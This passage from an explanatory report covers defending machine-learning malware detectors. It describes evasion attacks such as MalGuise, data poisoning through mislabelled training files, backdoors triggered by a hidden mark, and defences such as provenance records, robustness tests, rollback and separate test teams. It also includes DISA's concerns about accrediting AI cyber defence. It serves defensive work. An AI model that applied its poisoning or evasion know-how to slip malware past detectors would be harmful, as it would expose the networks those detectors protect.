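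Hoffman gives the example of a commercial antivirus product that protects a government network. The vendor retrains its model on data from all its customers and aims for high overall accuracy. The model may then learn a misleading pattern from unrelated networks, and a state could use that pattern to get malware past the government's defences.

Newer results support only part of this argument. In experiments by McFadden and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the F1 score in the first month from 80% to 75%. But over three years, the hardened detectors scored slightly better on average than the ordinary ones, and four of the seven improved. The researchers suggest that the altered apps gave the detectors more variety to learn from. Monthly retraining with altered apps scored within a point of ordinary monthly retraining, so combining adversarial training with regular retraining removed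 most of the conflict between them.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show how much depends on which files the developers attack. Their detector learns to represent old and new malware in the same way, so that it can apply what it learned from many old labelled files to a new month with only 500 labelled files. The researchers attacked it with MalGuise, which reroutes function calls in a Windows program through added code that does nothing.

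| Training | MalGuise success | Change in detection of unaltered malware | Time per monthly update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13% | – | 0.24 hours |
| Altered versions of the new malware | 5% | At most 4 percentage points | 0.76 hours |
| Altered versions of the new and old malware | 3% | Down 32 to 44 percentage points | 18.4 hours |

Applying the attack only to the new malware gave most of the protection with little downside, but applying it to the old malware as well ruined the detector. This may have happened because the altered files replaced the originals, leaving little unaltered malware in the training set. Training on both versions of each file would avoid that problem.

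These success rates cover only malware that all nine detectors in the study had caught before the attack, so the smallest test had only 54 programs. Both detectors trained against MalGuise still failed every time against projected gradient descent, and training against projected gradient descent did not reliably help against MalGuise.

Hoffman's claim that hardening harms detection is therefore too general, since the harm was small when developers trained detectors on altered versions of current malware along with unaltered files. The claim that defenders must keep rebalancing is better supported, because ordinary retraining weakened the hardened detectors and new disguises defeated them.

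### How half a percent of bad labels undid a detector

Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the model. If disguised malware enters the training set labelled as benign, adversarial training teaches the detector to let through malware disguised in the same way.

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured how much wrong labels in the training data can harm a malware classifier. They used five automatic tools to produce 44,347 altered Windows programs from 17 malware families. They added some of these programs to a classifier's training data, labelled a chosen share of them "harmless", and tested the retrained classifier on other altered programs.

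When mislabelled programs were added to make up 0.5% of the training data, the share of altered malware that evaded the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary files was 99.6% with and without the added programs, so a developer who ran only the usual accuracy test would not have noticed the change.

The attacker in this scenario only needs to release altered malware, wait for the defender to collect it, and rely on the defender's labelling software to mislabel it as harmless. This doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. In a training set of a million files, 0.5% is 5,000 files, but in a military unit's set of 20,000 it is only 100.

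When all the added programs were correctly labelled, however, evasion generally fell below the starting rate, which is the aim of adversarial training. The additions still helped when 10% of them were mislabelled, but increased evasion when 20% or more were. In a second, more varied collection, sorted by type of malware, the additions still reduced evasion with 20% mislabelled, from a much higher starting rate of 72.9%.

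The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% may overstate the danger for a well-trained detector. The classifier was trained on many similar samples, and it caught only 28% of the malware in the second collection. The researchers didn't separate training and test files by date or check that the altered programs still worked. The poison and the test files also came from the same tools, so the classifier may have learned to treat traces of those tools as harmless. But a real attacker could also use one tool for both purposes.

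In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) found that harmless programs altered to look malicious did more damage to a detector retrained on them than altered malware did. A defender who checks only suspicious files for poisoning would overlook the harmless programs.

### Checking the data before it reaches the model

The altered files that developers make themselves are the easiest to label, because each one keeps the label of the original. Developers should never use a detector to relabel them, since the files were altered to fool a detector. They should also check the output of the tools that alter the files, because one that Košťál and Jureček used sometimes returned the same file for many different inputs, or returned the input unchanged.

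Files collected from live networks take more work to label. Li and colleagues note that reliable labels for new malware require either an expert to take the program apart or a slow test in a sealed environment, and that neither scales. But monthly retraining may not need many labels. If an analyst took 30 minutes per file, 400 files would take 200 hours, or about five working weeks. A large headquarters could spare that much analyst time, but a small unit would need help.

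Developers also need to record where each file came from, when it arrived and who labelled it, so that they can remove everything from a source that later proves untrustworthy. Hoffman warns about sources that many defenders share and cites a case in which someone uploaded mutated ransomware to VirusTotal, possibly to poison its data. When models on many local networks send updates to a central model, an attacker who takes over a few of those networks can also corrupt the central model, which then passes the damage on to all the others.

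An automatic filter can discard files that look very different from trusted data. Kozák and Jureček describe one version, which treats each file as a point in space and removes any that fall outside a sphere. This conflicts with the purpose of retraining, because new kinds of malware also look different from the old. Sending such files to an analyst would be safer than deleting them.

Every retrained model also needs a robustness test before release, because evasion can rise sharply while ordinary accuracy stays the same. Suppose testers keep 1,000 altered malicious files that never enter the training data. If the current model misses 260 of them and its replacement misses 930, the testers should block the replacement. They also need to add new files regularly, because a model that detects last year's disguises can still miss newer ones.

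Even a good robustness test can miss a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until it receives a file with a particular mark. The testers don't know the mark, so their files are unlikely to contain it. Hoffman notes that an attacker might need to tamper with only 1% of the training samples to insert a backdoor. Records of where the training data came from are better protection against this than robustness tests.

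If poisoned data gets through, the defender has to be able to restore an earlier model, which means storing old models along with their training data, alarm thresholds and preprocessing software. The most recent backup may not be safe. If the bad files arrived in March and investigators find them in June, every model trained from March onward is suspect, and the defender has to go back to February's model, which will miss more of the newest malware.

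### What the Pentagon's network agency wants first

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs shared networks for the US military, faces the same problem with AI that acts on threats. Brian Hermann, its acquisition executive for cyber, discussed it at the TechNet Cyber conference in 2026. MeriTalk reports that he thinks AI could eventually do 75 to 80% of the routine work of defensive cyber operators and wants it to make some decisions in real time. He also said the department isn't ready to let AI make such decisions independently at scale.

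Hermann named poisoning as a risk because a poisoned system would respond wrongly to threats. He said the department has to be confident that it can accredit the AI's decisions and that adversaries haven't hijacked them. Accreditation is the formal approval a system needs before it can run on a military network. It is hard to apply to a model that changes every month, because approving one version doesn't show that the next is safe. One possible answer is to accredit the retraining procedure, with fixed tests that each new version has to pass.

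He expects that people will at first review and approve the response rules AI proposes, and that some rules will later take effect automatically. Human approval, like Project Griffin's controls, helps less when the AI wrongly does nothing, for example when a poisoned model proposes no rule for an intruder it has learned to ignore.

DISA is also combining its scattered security and operational data, which Hermann expected to finish by the end of the year. Having the data in one place should make it easier to trace where training data came from. But if many models are trained on the same store, an attacker who corrupts it could affect all of them.

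### A monthly cycle for the mail gateway

The people who test a model should not be the ones who trained it. The headquarters in the earlier examples could, for instance, give the two jobs to separate teams.

| Step | Who is responsible | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Collect new files | Gateway operators | Every file has a recorded source and date, and no single source dominates |
| Label the files | Malware analysts | An expert or a sealed test environment confirms each label, and no label rests on the current model's verdict alone |
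| Attack the new malware and retrain | Developers | Altered files keep their true labels, none are duplicates, and unaltered files stay in the mix |
| Test the new model | Separate test team | Detection at a 0.1% false positive rate, and resistance to altered files that the developers have never had |
| Run it beside the current model for a week | Gateway operators and analysts | The files on which the two models disagree, especially those that only the new model would deliver |
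| Approve the release | The officer who accepts the risk | The new model is no worse than the old one on either test, and the old one is ready to restore |
| Watch it in service | Gateway operators | The number of alarms each day, and whether the model catches altered test files that the test team sends through the gateway |

If the new model fails, the gateway keeps the current one for another month, and analysts can write signatures for the most urgent new malware in the meantime. The operators also need authority to switch off a model they suspect is poisoned, without waiting for an investigation to finish.

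The gateway then has to rely mainly on conventional tools. Hoffman points out that many vendors don't regard attacks on their models as a serious threat, because they use the models alongside other tools that can catch what the models miss. One such tool is a sandbox, a sealed environment that runs a suspicious file and records what it does. The gateway could also use signatures, block all attached programs, and hold documents that contain scripts until an analyst has looked at them.

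Capacity is the main difficulty. Suppose the gateway receives 50,000 attachments a day and the model normally sends 1% of them to a sandbox for five minutes each. Two sandboxes running around the clock can handle that. Without the model, checking every attachment would take about 174 sandboxes. If the headquarters has only 20, it can check fewer than 6,000 files a day and will have to decide in advance whose mail goes first. Laptops at forward posts may have no sandbox, so they would need up-to-date signatures and a list of approved programs, with everything else blocked. Switching the model off for a day as an exercise would show whether these arrangements work before an attack forces the headquarters to rely on them.
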